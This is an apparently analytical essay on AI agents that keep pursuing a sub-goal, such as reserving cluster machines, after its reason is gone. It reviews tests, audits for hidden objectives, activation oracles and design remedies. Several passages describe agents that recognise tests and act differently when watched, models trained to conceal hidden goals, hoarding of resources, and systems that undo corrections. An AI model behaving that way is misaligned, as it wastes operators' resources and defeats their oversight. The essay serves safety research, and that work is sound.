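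An agent can also confirm that it has read the cancellation and then act as if the simulation were on. To find out what an agent believes, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map would have been right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have come from a wrong picture of the map, though the reconstruction was rough, with about 70% of the squares correct. On the cluster, a similar probe might show that the agent still represents the simulation as running, in which case it is misinformed.

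### Misses

The test can also miss a leftover goal, because the message that removes the parent goal may change something else as well. In an example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, for a user, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Under their definition, a naive observer would conclude that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have made harmlessness outweigh helpfulness.

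On the cluster, telling the agent "we're cancelling the simulation to save money" gives it a new reason to release the machines, so it might release them even if it still has a leftover goal. The safest message says only that the simulation is cancelled. Agents in the other two sets should get a message with the same wording about an unrelated job.

An agent that recognises the test may release the machines because it expects someone to be watching. It may not mention this, so researchers have begun to look for the belief inside the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes using an *activation oracle*, a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about a model's internal activity. The researchers ask the oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then repeat the question with the two words swapped, because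 the oracle may favour whichever comes last. Test results can also be compared with what agents do after real cancellations. If agents release the machines in every test but keep them after a third of the real cancellations, they can probably tell when they are being tested.

A goal may also appear only after the test. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured how *fine-tuning*, or further training on a particular kind of task, changed models' tendency to express traits such as narcissism. The change became pronounced only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, so an earlier test could easily have missed it. Two of the training methods produced virtually no change even then. Similarly, a removal test on an agent that has reserved machines twice may be weak evidence about the same agent after 500 reservations.

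Finally, the removal test measures actions but doesn't show what produced them. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a set of tasks that tempt agents to break rules, varies whether breaking a rule is useful. Models responded to usefulness, but the paper cautions that this doesn't reveal their underlying goals. It also treats the models' written reasoning as fallible evidence.

### Deleting the goal itself

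To detect such a goal, Goertzel proposes deleting it and leaving everything else in place. He distinguishes three grades of having a goal. A goal is *stored* if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere in the system. It is *stable* if the system's deliberate changes to itself don't lead it away from the goal, the subject of his earlier paper, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024). It is *possessed* if the system's own processes would rebuild it after damage.

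Damaging copies of an agent and timing their recovery could show how entrenched a goal has become. Researchers could delete the sentence that states the goal, erase the memories that support it, or cut its links to action.

Plotting recovery time against the amount of damage shows how much damage of each kind the goal can absorb, which he calls its "regenerative depth". Researchers could use the results for some kinds of damage to predict recovery from kinds they had held back, then check the prediction. According to the essay, a longer technical paper of the same title gives the underlying theory, with proofs and instructions for building the system. The essay says only that the experiments "will be done soon".

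Goertzel thinks that most present AI systems merely store their goals, and one experiment partly supports him. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd et al., 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model writing programs with two to four listed subtasks. The model kept going back to the task description to determine what to do next. When the researchers changed what 250 of the model's components read there, it switched to a different subtask about 94% of the time. If such a model rereads its goal from the text, deleting the text should remove the goal. But these programs were short, and the researchers replaced the goal instead of deleting it. In the stock-market experiments, some agents kept trading for profit after their instructions were edited, apparently because the transcript still showed the old goal.

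The deletion test cannot identify a leftover goal by itself. If the simulation is still on and somebody deletes "keep 200 machines reserved", any competent agent will work out again that it needs the machines. The goal returns quickly, but only because its reason is still there. The researchers therefore have to combine the two tests:

| Simulation | Reservation goal after deletion | Likely explanation |
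|---|---|---|
| On | Returns | The agent derived it again from the simulation, or wants the machines anyway |
| On | Stays gone | The agent had only stored the goal, and no longer sees that the simulation needs it |
| Cancelled | Returns | Memories or habits keep the goal going, or it has another reason |
| Cancelled | Stays gone | The goal existed only in the deleted sentence |

Goertzel notes that repairing the same damage by different routes can produce different goals, which would show that the system never held one definite goal. An agent that starts from its memories of guarding the machines might write down "keep 200 machines reserved". If it starts from its memories of preparing the simulation, it might write "keep enough machines for the simulation", which, unlike the first version, states what the machines are for.

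### Audits for hidden goals

Both tests need someone to name the goal first, whereas an audit looks for a goal that the auditors haven't been told about. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

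One model and four teams are too few to show which methods work, and people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. In each attempt it questioned the model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

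The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best addition raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many different text openings, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the tougher training against confession.

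One of these tools pushed models towards honesty, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Pressing an agent to confess to leftover goals risks producing false confessions in the same way.

The audits were also much easier when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it than when they had learned it from examples. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had the tougher training against confession. A leftover goal usually comes from practice, so it may be more like the harder cases, though nobody trains an agent to hide such a goal. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to goals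 that arise less deliberately.

An audit does not show whether an agent still has a reason for a goal. The implanted behaviours had no parent goals, and the investigator did not have to explain them. In the reservation example, a successful audit would show that the agent likes to hold machines. The removal test could then show whether holding them serves a further purpose.

### Reading internal activity

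Continuous monitoring needs something quicker than an audit. Chen and colleagues had found in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that character traits can correspond to particular directions in a model's internal activity, and that training can push a model along them. In the largest recent study of this kind, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a model's usual helpful character from other characters:

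1. Ask the model to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and record its average internal activity in each role.
2. Record its average activity when it answers as itself.
3. Subtract the average for the roles from the average for the usual character. The difference is the "Assistant Axis".
4. During later conversations, measure how far the model's activity lies along this axis.

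Three open models stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations about users' emotional problems or the nature of AI. In a test on one of the models, its position on the axis after the first message had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the second, which accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. For instance, the model moved about equally far from its usual character when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. When Lu and colleagues limited how far the activity could move along the axis, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them fell by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of ability did not fall.

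This kind of monitoring would probably miss the reservation, because an agent can hold 200 useless machines while remaining courteous, methodical and in character. A model's position on the axis also depended mostly on the latest user message, whereas a leftover goal persists across tasks.

Other methods try to read the goal itself. Sen Sharma and colleagues turned the activity of 122 components into a description of what the model was about to do. Three tokens before the model began writing the code for a subtask, the description matched that subtask in over 90% of cases. But the method averaged only 36.2% accuracy at naming the rule behind a set of examples, such as giving a word's opposite. It also describes what the model will do next without explaining why.

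An activation oracle can answer more general questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested a version that is especially useful for a system that changes, giving the oracle the difference between a model's activity on the same prompt before and after fine-tuning. The oracle's answers reflected what training had changed. In one case, it identified from an unrelated prompt that a model had learned to give risky financial advice. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an oracle as a second check on models that denied having a hidden goal.

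The oracle in *Telling FIBS* was trained on the original model, so the activity of the altered models was slightly unfamiliar to it. Training an oracle on the altered model could address this, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that doing so can leave it with blind spots for particular concepts. If an agent's handling of machines were one of those concepts, the oracle would miss the reservation after every update.

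Researchers could also ask an oracle what the reservation is for. That would be the most direct way to find the reason, but none of these experiments tested it after the parent goal had been removed. Even a correct reading might not show what drives the behaviour. Arghal and colleagues could read the agent's approximate position from a single layer, but replacing the activity in one layer did not change what the agent did.

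### Monitoring a system that keeps changing

| Method | Can it show that the goal is there? | Can it show whether the goal has a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching ordinary behaviour | Yes, if the goal leads to visible actions | No, while the parent goal is in force |
| Removal test | Yes, if someone names the goal first | Yes, for each parent goal the researchers remove |
| Deletion test | Yes, and it helps show what sustains it | Only together with a removal test |
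| Audit | Sometimes, even if nobody has named it | No |
| Trait directions | No, they show changes in character | No |
| Activation oracle | Sometimes | Perhaps, but nobody has tested this |

The removal test gives the best evidence about reasons, but it takes too many runs to use on every goal. Testing one child goal takes 150 runs in the example, so an agent with 40 child goals would need 6,000 runs after every change it made to itself. A quicker check has to come first to select which goals to test. Suppose two of the 40 goals are leftover, and the check flags 80% of leftover goals and 10% of the others. On average, it will flag 1.6 leftover goals and 3.8 others, and testing those 5.4 goals will take 810 runs. It will also miss an average of 0.4 leftover goals.

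A sensible order would be:

1. *Watch what happens when parent goals end.* Jobs on a cluster finish or get cancelled all the time, and each ending is a free trial without a comparison group. A reservation that outlasts its job by more than a reasonable delay goes on the list of suspects.
2. *Compare internal readings before and after each change.* The same prompts and the same oracle should serve for both readings. Researchers can check the oracle for blind spots by planting a known goal in a copy of the agent.
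3. *Audit the agent at intervals, and whenever the readings jump.* This may turn up goals that are on nobody's list.
4. *Run the removal test on the suspects,* using copies so that the test doesn't alter the agent itself.
5. *Delete any goal that survives the removal test from another copy,* and see whether it returns. If it doesn't, deleting the sentence is enough. If it does, the memories or weights that rebuild it need to change too.
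6. *Repeat the removal test after later changes,* including on goals that passed before.

The last step, repeating the tests, is necessary because a result applies only to the version of the agent that the researchers copied. An agent that rewrites its memory every night may have lost the note about the simulation since the test. Repetition can also catch goals that the quick check missed by chance, but it won't help with an agent that recognises every test.

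## How could a design prevent it?

Testing an agent for leftover goals after every change takes a lot of work, so it would be better to build agents that drop a goal once they have lost the reason for it. The oldest proposal is to store the reason with the goal.

### Recording the reason

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that records the reasons for another program's beliefs and withdraws beliefs that have lost their support. Doyle later wrote that the method applies to "all sorts of mental structures", which would include goals.

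The system stores statements and *justifications*, which record that some statements support another. Each justification has two lists of statements, and is valid only when the system accepts everything on the first list and nothing on the second. The system accepts a statement only if at least one justification for it is valid.

For goals, a justification is a *dependency record*, a stored link from a goal to the goals and beliefs that justify it. The record for the reserved machines might be:

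- *Must be accepted:* "finish the simulation by 31 March" and "the simulation needs 200 machines"
- *Must not be accepted:* "the simulation is finished"
- *Supports:* "keep 200 machines reserved"

If the group cancels the simulation, the agent withdraws the first statement and the reservation loses its justification. The same happens if a trial run shows that 40 machines are enough, or if the simulation finishes early. If a forecasting job also needs the machines, the reservation has a second justification and stays in place until the forecast ends too.

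Doyle's system keeps unsupported statements in storage and only marks them as not accepted. If the group revives the simulation a week later, the reservation comes back without any new reasoning. Dependency records therefore also address Wang's worry that an agent may again need a goal it dropped along with the parent goal.

Goals can also support each other in a circle. Suppose the agent runs a monitoring program because the reserved machines need watching. Later it notes that the program runs on those machines, which is a second reason to keep them. If the group then cancels the simulation, the agent still has the program as a reason to keep the machines, and the machines as a reason to keep the program.

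| Goal | Reasons on record | Reasons left after the cancellation | Traces back to a final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 200 machines reserved | Simulation, monitoring | 1 | No |
| Keep the monitoring program running | Reservation | 1 | No |

An agent that counted reasons, and dropped only the goals with none left, would keep both of these forever. To avoid that, it has to start from its final goals and work outwards:

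1. Mark the final goals, such as carrying out the group's current instructions.
2. Mark any goal with a valid justification that rests only on marked goals and accepted beliefs.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.
4. Drop every goal without a mark.

Neither the reservation nor the monitoring is marked, so both are removed. Doyle's system likewise requires beliefs to have a chain of support that is not circular.

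Storage is a minor problem, since an agent with 40 child goals needs only a few dozen records. Making those records accurate is harder. A program built on Doyle's system records a justification whenever it derives something, so the records come directly from its reasoning. A language-model agent would have to describe its reasons in words, and models often give reasons that had little to do with their choices. The system has no way to tell these invented justifications from true ones.

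A dependency record also has no effect on a process that doesn't read it. The agent might remove the reservation from its list while a nightly script keeps renewing it or a cached value keeps giving it priority. And the fourth step protects any goal the agent has listed as final, even if it did so by mistake.

Finally, the designer has to decide what happens to goals with no record. Dropping them all would end useful habits, such as copying results before each restart, but keeping them all would also preserve leftover goals. The agent could ask the group about each one, but that takes people's time.

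### Holding a goal on a condition

Much of the formal work on when agents should drop goals began from the opposite worry, that an agent which reconsiders its plans too readily will never finish anything. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set out the conditions under which an agent can give up a goal. In their theory, an agent can hold a goal p relative to some condition q, and it then keeps p at least until it believes one of the following:

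1. p is now true.
2. p will never be true.
3. q is false.

Here p could be "200 machines are reserved" and q "the group still wants the simulation". Without the third clause, the agent is what they call *fanatical*. It would keep trying to get the machines after the cancellation, because it has not succeeded and still could.

The third clause allows the agent to drop the goal but doesn't require it to. If the agent believes that p is already true or never will be, other parts of the theory force it to stop trying, because its goals must be compatible with its beliefs. They don't force it to stop when it believes q is false, so an agent that learns of the cancellation and keeps trying to get its machines still satisfies the definition. To rule out leftover goals, a designer would have to add a converse rule, that the agent must drop p when it believes q is false and has no other reason for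 p.

The designer also has to choose q well. If q mentions only the simulation, the converse rule will release machines that a forecasting job now needs. If q is vague, such as "the machines are useful", almost any invented reason will satisfy it.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), treated beliefs, goals and intentions separately. This let them define several *commitment strategies*, which are rules for how long an agent keeps an intention. Suppose the agent intends to reserve 200 machines and has 120 so far. The table shows what it does if it then hears that the cluster has no more to give, or that the group has cancelled the simulation.

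| Strategy | Keeps the intention until | No more machines | Simulation cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or that it cannot | Stops | Keeps trying |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or it no longer has the goal | Stops | Stops if it has also dropped the goal of having the machines |

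In Rao and Georgeff's model, an agent can intend only its goals, and its goals must be things it believes it can achieve. To keep its intention, a blind agent therefore has to refuse to believe that the cluster is full. An open-minded agent gives up the intention because it has lost the goal.

The last cell of the table is the important one for leftover goals. Being open-minded helps only if the cancellation removes both the goal of running the simulation and the goal of having the machines. The strategy connects intentions to goals but not child goals to their parents, so an open-minded agent with a leftover goal will keep forming intentions to serve it.

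### Storing the child with its parent

Khan and Lespérance, in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, link each child goal to its parent. When their agent adopts a child goal, it stores "parent and child" as a single goal, rather than the child alone, and gives it a lower priority than the parent. When the agent drops the parent, it deletes every stored goal that implies the parent, including the combined goal.

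In their example, an agent wants always to be rich. It decides to work hard in order to be rich, and to be energetic in order to work hard. Its list then contains three goals:

- be rich
- be rich and work hard
- be rich, work hard and be energetic

If the agent drops the goal of working hard, the second and third goals disappear and the first remains. Khan and Lespérance prove that a child goal disappears when the agent explicitly drops its parent, unless the child will now happen anyway. They also prove that dropping a child leaves the parent in place. So in their logic, the reservation ends when the group cancels the simulation and the agent drops that goal.

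They say that an agent should also drop a child goal when its parent becomes impossible or is achieved, but they give no theorem for either case. Impossibility causes little trouble, because if the simulation can no longer run, then "run the simulation and keep the machines" is also impossible, and the agent drops the combined goal.

When the parent goal succeeds, however, their definitions appear to produce a leftover goal. Suppose the parent is "finish the simulation at some point" and the child is "always keep 200 machines reserved". The agent stores the two as one combined goal. Once the simulation has finished, the first half is satisfied and only the second remains, so the agent keeps reserving the machines unless it takes a further step to drop the goal. Rewording the child as "keep 200 machines reserved until the simulation is finished" solves the problem, because finishing then satisfies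 both halves. But the designer or the agent has to think of the end point when the agent adopts the goal.

An agent using the logic can also drop a goal too soon. It can adopt a child goal only if it does not already have that goal, so when the forecasting job arrives, it cannot record the job as a second reason for the same reservation. If the group then cancels the simulation, the agent drops the reservation and has to reserve the machines again for the forecast. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that their definition of a subgoal assumes a single parent, and they intended to relax that assumption.

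The agent in this design is idealised. Whatever it knows is true, and it learns of every action that anyone takes, so it could never miss the cancellation message. At every step it also reselects which goals to pursue, taking the highest-priority set that is consistent with what it knows. *A Logical Account of Prioritized Goals and their Dynamics*, a companion paper, concedes that this could be called a waste of resources. Neither paper tries to make the reasoning fast.

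Khan (2018) extends these ideas in a dissertation on how agents adopt and drop goals and subgoals. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* also extends them, defining how a programmed agent should abort or suspend each common type of goal. Suspension would suit a group that pauses its simulation for a week, since the agent could release the machines without forgetting that it will need them again.

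Khan and Lespérance also describe an earlier approach by Shapiro and others, in which an agent adopts a goal when somebody requests it and keeps the goal until that person cancels the request. This resembles the standard of authorisation, but cancelling a request protects only against goals that somebody asked for. The group requested a simulation but not a reservation, so it has no request for a reservation to cancel.

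All these remedies depend on a written reason, so they fail if the agent never recorded why it wanted the machines, or if it lost the record when it summarised its memory. Storing the records where the agent cannot rewrite them would prevent the second problem, but not the first.

### Letting goals expire

If a goal has an expiry date, an agent doesn't need a record of the goal's purpose to know when to stop. Many computer networks already set time limits on resources. A home router, for example, lends each device an address for a fixed period and takes it back if the device doesn't renew it. An agent could likewise reserve its machines for two days at a time. If nobody renews the reservation, it ends, even if every note about the simulation has disappeared.

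Shorter periods waste fewer machine-hours but need more checks. Suppose idle machines waste 1 unit a day, roughly as in the original example, each check uses 0.1 units, and the reason for a reservation lasts 20 days on average. When a reason ends, the reservation outlasts it by about half a period.

| Length of period | Cost of checks per day | Cost of idle machines per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
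| 1 day | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 2 days | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 7 days | 0.014 | 0.175 | 0.189 |

The best length is approximately

√(2 × cost of a check × average life of a reason / daily cost of idling)

which here is √(2 × 0.1 × 20 / 1) = 2 days.

That calculation assumes that renewals never fail by accident. If there is a 1% chance at each renewal that a needed reservation lapses, because the agent has crashed or the person in charge is on holiday, and the lapse destroys the 60 units the reservation was worth, then each renewal adds an average loss of 0.6 units. The best length rises to √(2 × 0.7 × 20) = 5.3 days. Accidental lapses cause a far greater loss than the effort of checking, so making renewal more reliable would save more than reducing that effort.

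Expiry doesn't work if renewal is automatic, as it is with the nightly script that keeps the reservation going. The designer therefore has to require a reason for each renewal, but an agent that wants the machines for their own sake can still supply one, such as "buffer for busy periods". If the group renews the goal instead, the goal at least stays authorised. But an agent with 40 child goals, each renewed every five days, would send the group eight requests a day, and people would probably start approving them without looking.

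### Working out the value again

An agent that calculated the reservation's worth from its final goals every morning would not need a record or an expiry date. Herd and colleagues describe this as the most common proposal in the literature on the safety of advanced AI. The designer fixes the agent's final goals and prevents anything that merely predicts success from becoming a goal. Each time the agent acts, it traces the action's consequences all the way to those goals.

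Predicting the results of every possible plan takes a lot of computing power. If an agent has 10 possible actions at each step and looks 5 steps ahead, it has 100,000 sequences to compare. If it looks 10 steps ahead, it has 10 billion. An agent with cached values reads 10 stored numbers and picks the action with the largest. Real planners skip most of the sequences, but they need a way to choose which ones to skip, and Herd and colleagues cite a proposal that people use cached values for this. They add that an agent also has to choose what to think about. If it needed a full prediction to evaluate every line of thought, it could be too slow to compete with an agent that took shortcuts.

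They suggest a compromise in which cached values guide the agent's thoughts and full predictions decide its actions. This would catch a leftover goal whenever the agent considered the action that served it. But the agent evaluates only the options that come to mind. If its cached values never lead it to think of releasing the machines, and the reservation continues without any action, the agent may never do the full calculation. The stock-market experiments showed how easily inaction can preserve an old goal. A regular review that lists everything the agent is holding would help, but it would take more computing.

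Herd and colleagues are more concerned about representation drift, in which the agent reinterprets its fixed goals as it learns. Suppose the final goal is "support the group's research". After reading the group's papers, the agent concludes that the group's theoretical work matters more than its simulations, and that same morning it releases the machines in the middle of a simulation run. The agent has no other values that would stop it, so the change that removes leftover goals also removes a protection against sudden mistakes.

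Herd and colleagues think it wise to have the agent check its interpretation with people, but they do not think this solves the problem. The agent could reinterpret an instruction such as "check with me before you do anything I might not like" nearly as easily as the goal the instruction is meant to protect. If the design rigidly defines whom the agent should ask, other people could try to exploit that definition to take control.

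Recalculation also doesn't fix the problem of a means that has already become a final goal. If "hold many machines" is on the agent's list of final goals, the agent will correctly conclude every morning that it should keep its machines.

### Controlling how a system changes itself

A self-modifying system could lose any of these safeguards when it rewrites itself. In 2024 Goertzel proposed giving such systems *metagoals*, which are goals about the system's own goals. One family is meant to keep the goals stable while leaving the system fairly free to change in other ways. The other lets the goals change but controls how fast they do. He favours combining the two.

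His proposals draw on the *contraction mapping theorem*. A process is a contraction if it brings any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion. The theorem shows that repeating such a process leads to a single end point, wherever it starts.

Suppose, for example, that w is the weight the agent gives to holding machines for their own sake, and that each rewrite changes it to

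new w = 0.5 × old w + 0.1

An agent that starts at 0.8 goes to 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.275. One that starts at 0 goes to 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175. Each rewrite halves the gap between them, and both approach 0.2, where a further rewrite changes nothing.

This makes the system predictable, but it doesn't guarantee a good end point. The second agent began with no attachment to the machines and ended with a permanent one. Goertzel also uses approximate versions of Schauder's theorem, which guarantees under certain conditions that at least one stable point exists. That theorem is weaker because there may be several such points, and the system may never reach any of them.

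A metagoal of stability could therefore preserve a leftover goal just as well as any other. A better metagoal would protect the links between goals and their reasons, for instance by rejecting any rewrite that deletes the note about the simulation but keeps the reservation. The system would have to check every rewrite for broken links, which is feasible for a list of goals in a file but not, at present, for changes to a model's weights. Goertzel argues that balancing stability against change will often give a system a high degree of self-understanding as a side effect. That would help with leftover goals, but his argument is theoretical.

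Designers can also limit drift by slowing the changes down, which leaves time for more repair between them. If each change adds 1 unit of drift and is followed by one round of repair that removes 5% of the total, drift stays below 20 units. Eight rounds between changes leave 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the drift each time, which lowers the ceiling to 1 / (1 − 0.66), or about 3 units. However, if each round takes the same time, the system improves itself only an eighth as often, which a developer may find hard to accept if competitors do not wait.

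More repair also makes the system harder to correct if it treats corrections as damage. If each round of repair removes 5% of what remains of a correction, about a third of the correction is gone after eight rounds. If each round removes 20%, 83% is gone.

A design could keep a reference copy of the goals outside the agent and have the repair process restore the agent to that copy. The group could then correct a goal by editing the reference. But an intruder could edit it too, and the agent would then restore itself to the intruder's goals. If the reference still lists the reservation, the repair process will also bring it back after every attempt to remove it, so the reference needs to include reasons as well as goals.

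### Keeping commitments outside the model

In August 2026, *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* described an agent that keeps its commitments outside the language model. The model can suggest goals, hypotheses, experiments and actions, but ordinary code decides what to accept. The code counts a rule about the world as tested only if the model predicted a result before acting and the code then found that result. The code also decides when a goal has been achieved, so the model cannot finish a task by saying it is done.

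The design handles commitment drift and binding drift separately. Commitment drift means the intention has gone missing, so the design keeps a store of plans that code checks regardless of what the model is attending to. Binding drift means the model loses track of what a goal refers to. On the cluster, an agent with binding drift might mean to release the simulation's machines and release the forecast's machines by mistake. To prevent this, the design shows the model each goal next to the objects it concerns, in the same place every turn.

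The experiment tested each remedy by switching it off while an agent played a game from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Without the store, there is no plan to measure drift against, so in every run the software also computed the plan that the complete system would have followed and kept it hidden from the agent.

| Switched off | Share of steps that abandoned the plan | Binding errors | Runs that formed hypotheses about effects |
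|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Link between goals and objects | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Commitment store | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2 of 3 |
| Both | Undefined | Undefined | 0 of 4 |

The jump from 0.00 to 1.00 comes from only one game, and one of the three runs without the store produced no plan to compare. The jump may also follow partly from the set-up, because code keeps the agent on the plan when it has the store, while an agent without the store has to match a plan it has never seen. The result shows that this agent did not arrive at the same plan unaided, but not that it adopted a plan and then drifted away from it.

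Removing the link between goals and objects caused no binding errors in this game or a second one, because code already controlled what the agent's actions hit. With both remedies off, the agent never formed a hypothesis. None of the 52 runs completed a level, with or without the remedies, so there is no evidence yet that the design helps an agent succeed. The design used only 15% as many model calls and 38% as many tokens as the bare model.

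Code can also keep a wrong record. An early bug credited clicks to the wrong object 96 times in one run, which made the agent appear to drift when it had not.

The store stops an agent from losing a goal it should keep, but none of the reported conditions tested whether the agent drops a leftover goal, one whose reason has gone. A store that carries out its plans regardless of what the model is attending to could hold the machines long after the cancellation. If the store also contained dependency records, code could check before each step that the plan still had support. Compaction deleted the instruction about Summer Yue's inbox, but it could not delete a record kept in the store. StateForge, the tool for users who change their minds, already removes conclusions that depended on a withdrawn requirement, but it relies on another model to notice those conclusions.

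### Goals in the weights

An outside store can block actions that serve a leftover goal, but it cannot remove a goal that training has put into a model's weights. If the store releases the machines, a model that has learned to hoard them may propose reserving them again for a new reason.

The tested remedies change the training instead. In the experiments with keys and shields, agents improved once their training included enough situations where the means was useless. The equivalent for a language-model agent would be to train it on tasks where the parent goal ends partway through, and score it on whether it then stops pursuing the means.

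A few such tasks may not be enough, because an agent can fail them all and still score well enough for training to stop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this for the case where revealing levels are rare. Designers could use more of these tasks, or concentrate training on the ones where the agent does worst.

Designers would also have to vary how the agent's reason for pursuing a means ends. An agent that has seen only cancellations might learn to release its machines when it reads the word "cancelled", but keep them when the simulation succeeds. This remedy works only for means that the designers thought to include. In the experiments with keys and shields, agents were trained in the better conditions from the start, so the results don't show how to remove the goal from an agent that already has it.

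The table shows how each remedy applies to the main ways an agent can lose the reason for a goal but keep the goal. Most entries are inferred from how the remedies work, because few have been tested directly.

| Remedy | Forgotten reason | Cached value that lags | Means rewarded in training | Old goal copied from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency records | Works if the agent recorded the reason and kept the record | Works only if the agent consults the record before acting | No, since there was never a reason to record | Can identify which text is out of date |
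| Goals held on a condition | Works if the condition survives and its failure forces a drop | No | No | Works only if the agent checks the condition |
| Expiry | Works unless renewal is automatic | Ends the reservation, but the agent may make a new one | Ends the reservation, but the agent may make a new one | Fails if the agent also copies its past renewals |
| Recalculating from final goals | Works without any record | Works, at a high computing cost | No, if the means has become a final goal | Untested |
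| Metagoals and slower changes | Can protect the links, but cannot restore lost ones | No | No, and may preserve the goal | No |
| Commitments stored outside the model | Works if the store includes reasons | Can block the action, but leaves the value unchanged | Can block the action, but leaves the goal in place | Can block the action, if the store is up to date |
| Training on cases where the means is useless | No | Lowers the value while training continues | Works in small games | Untested |
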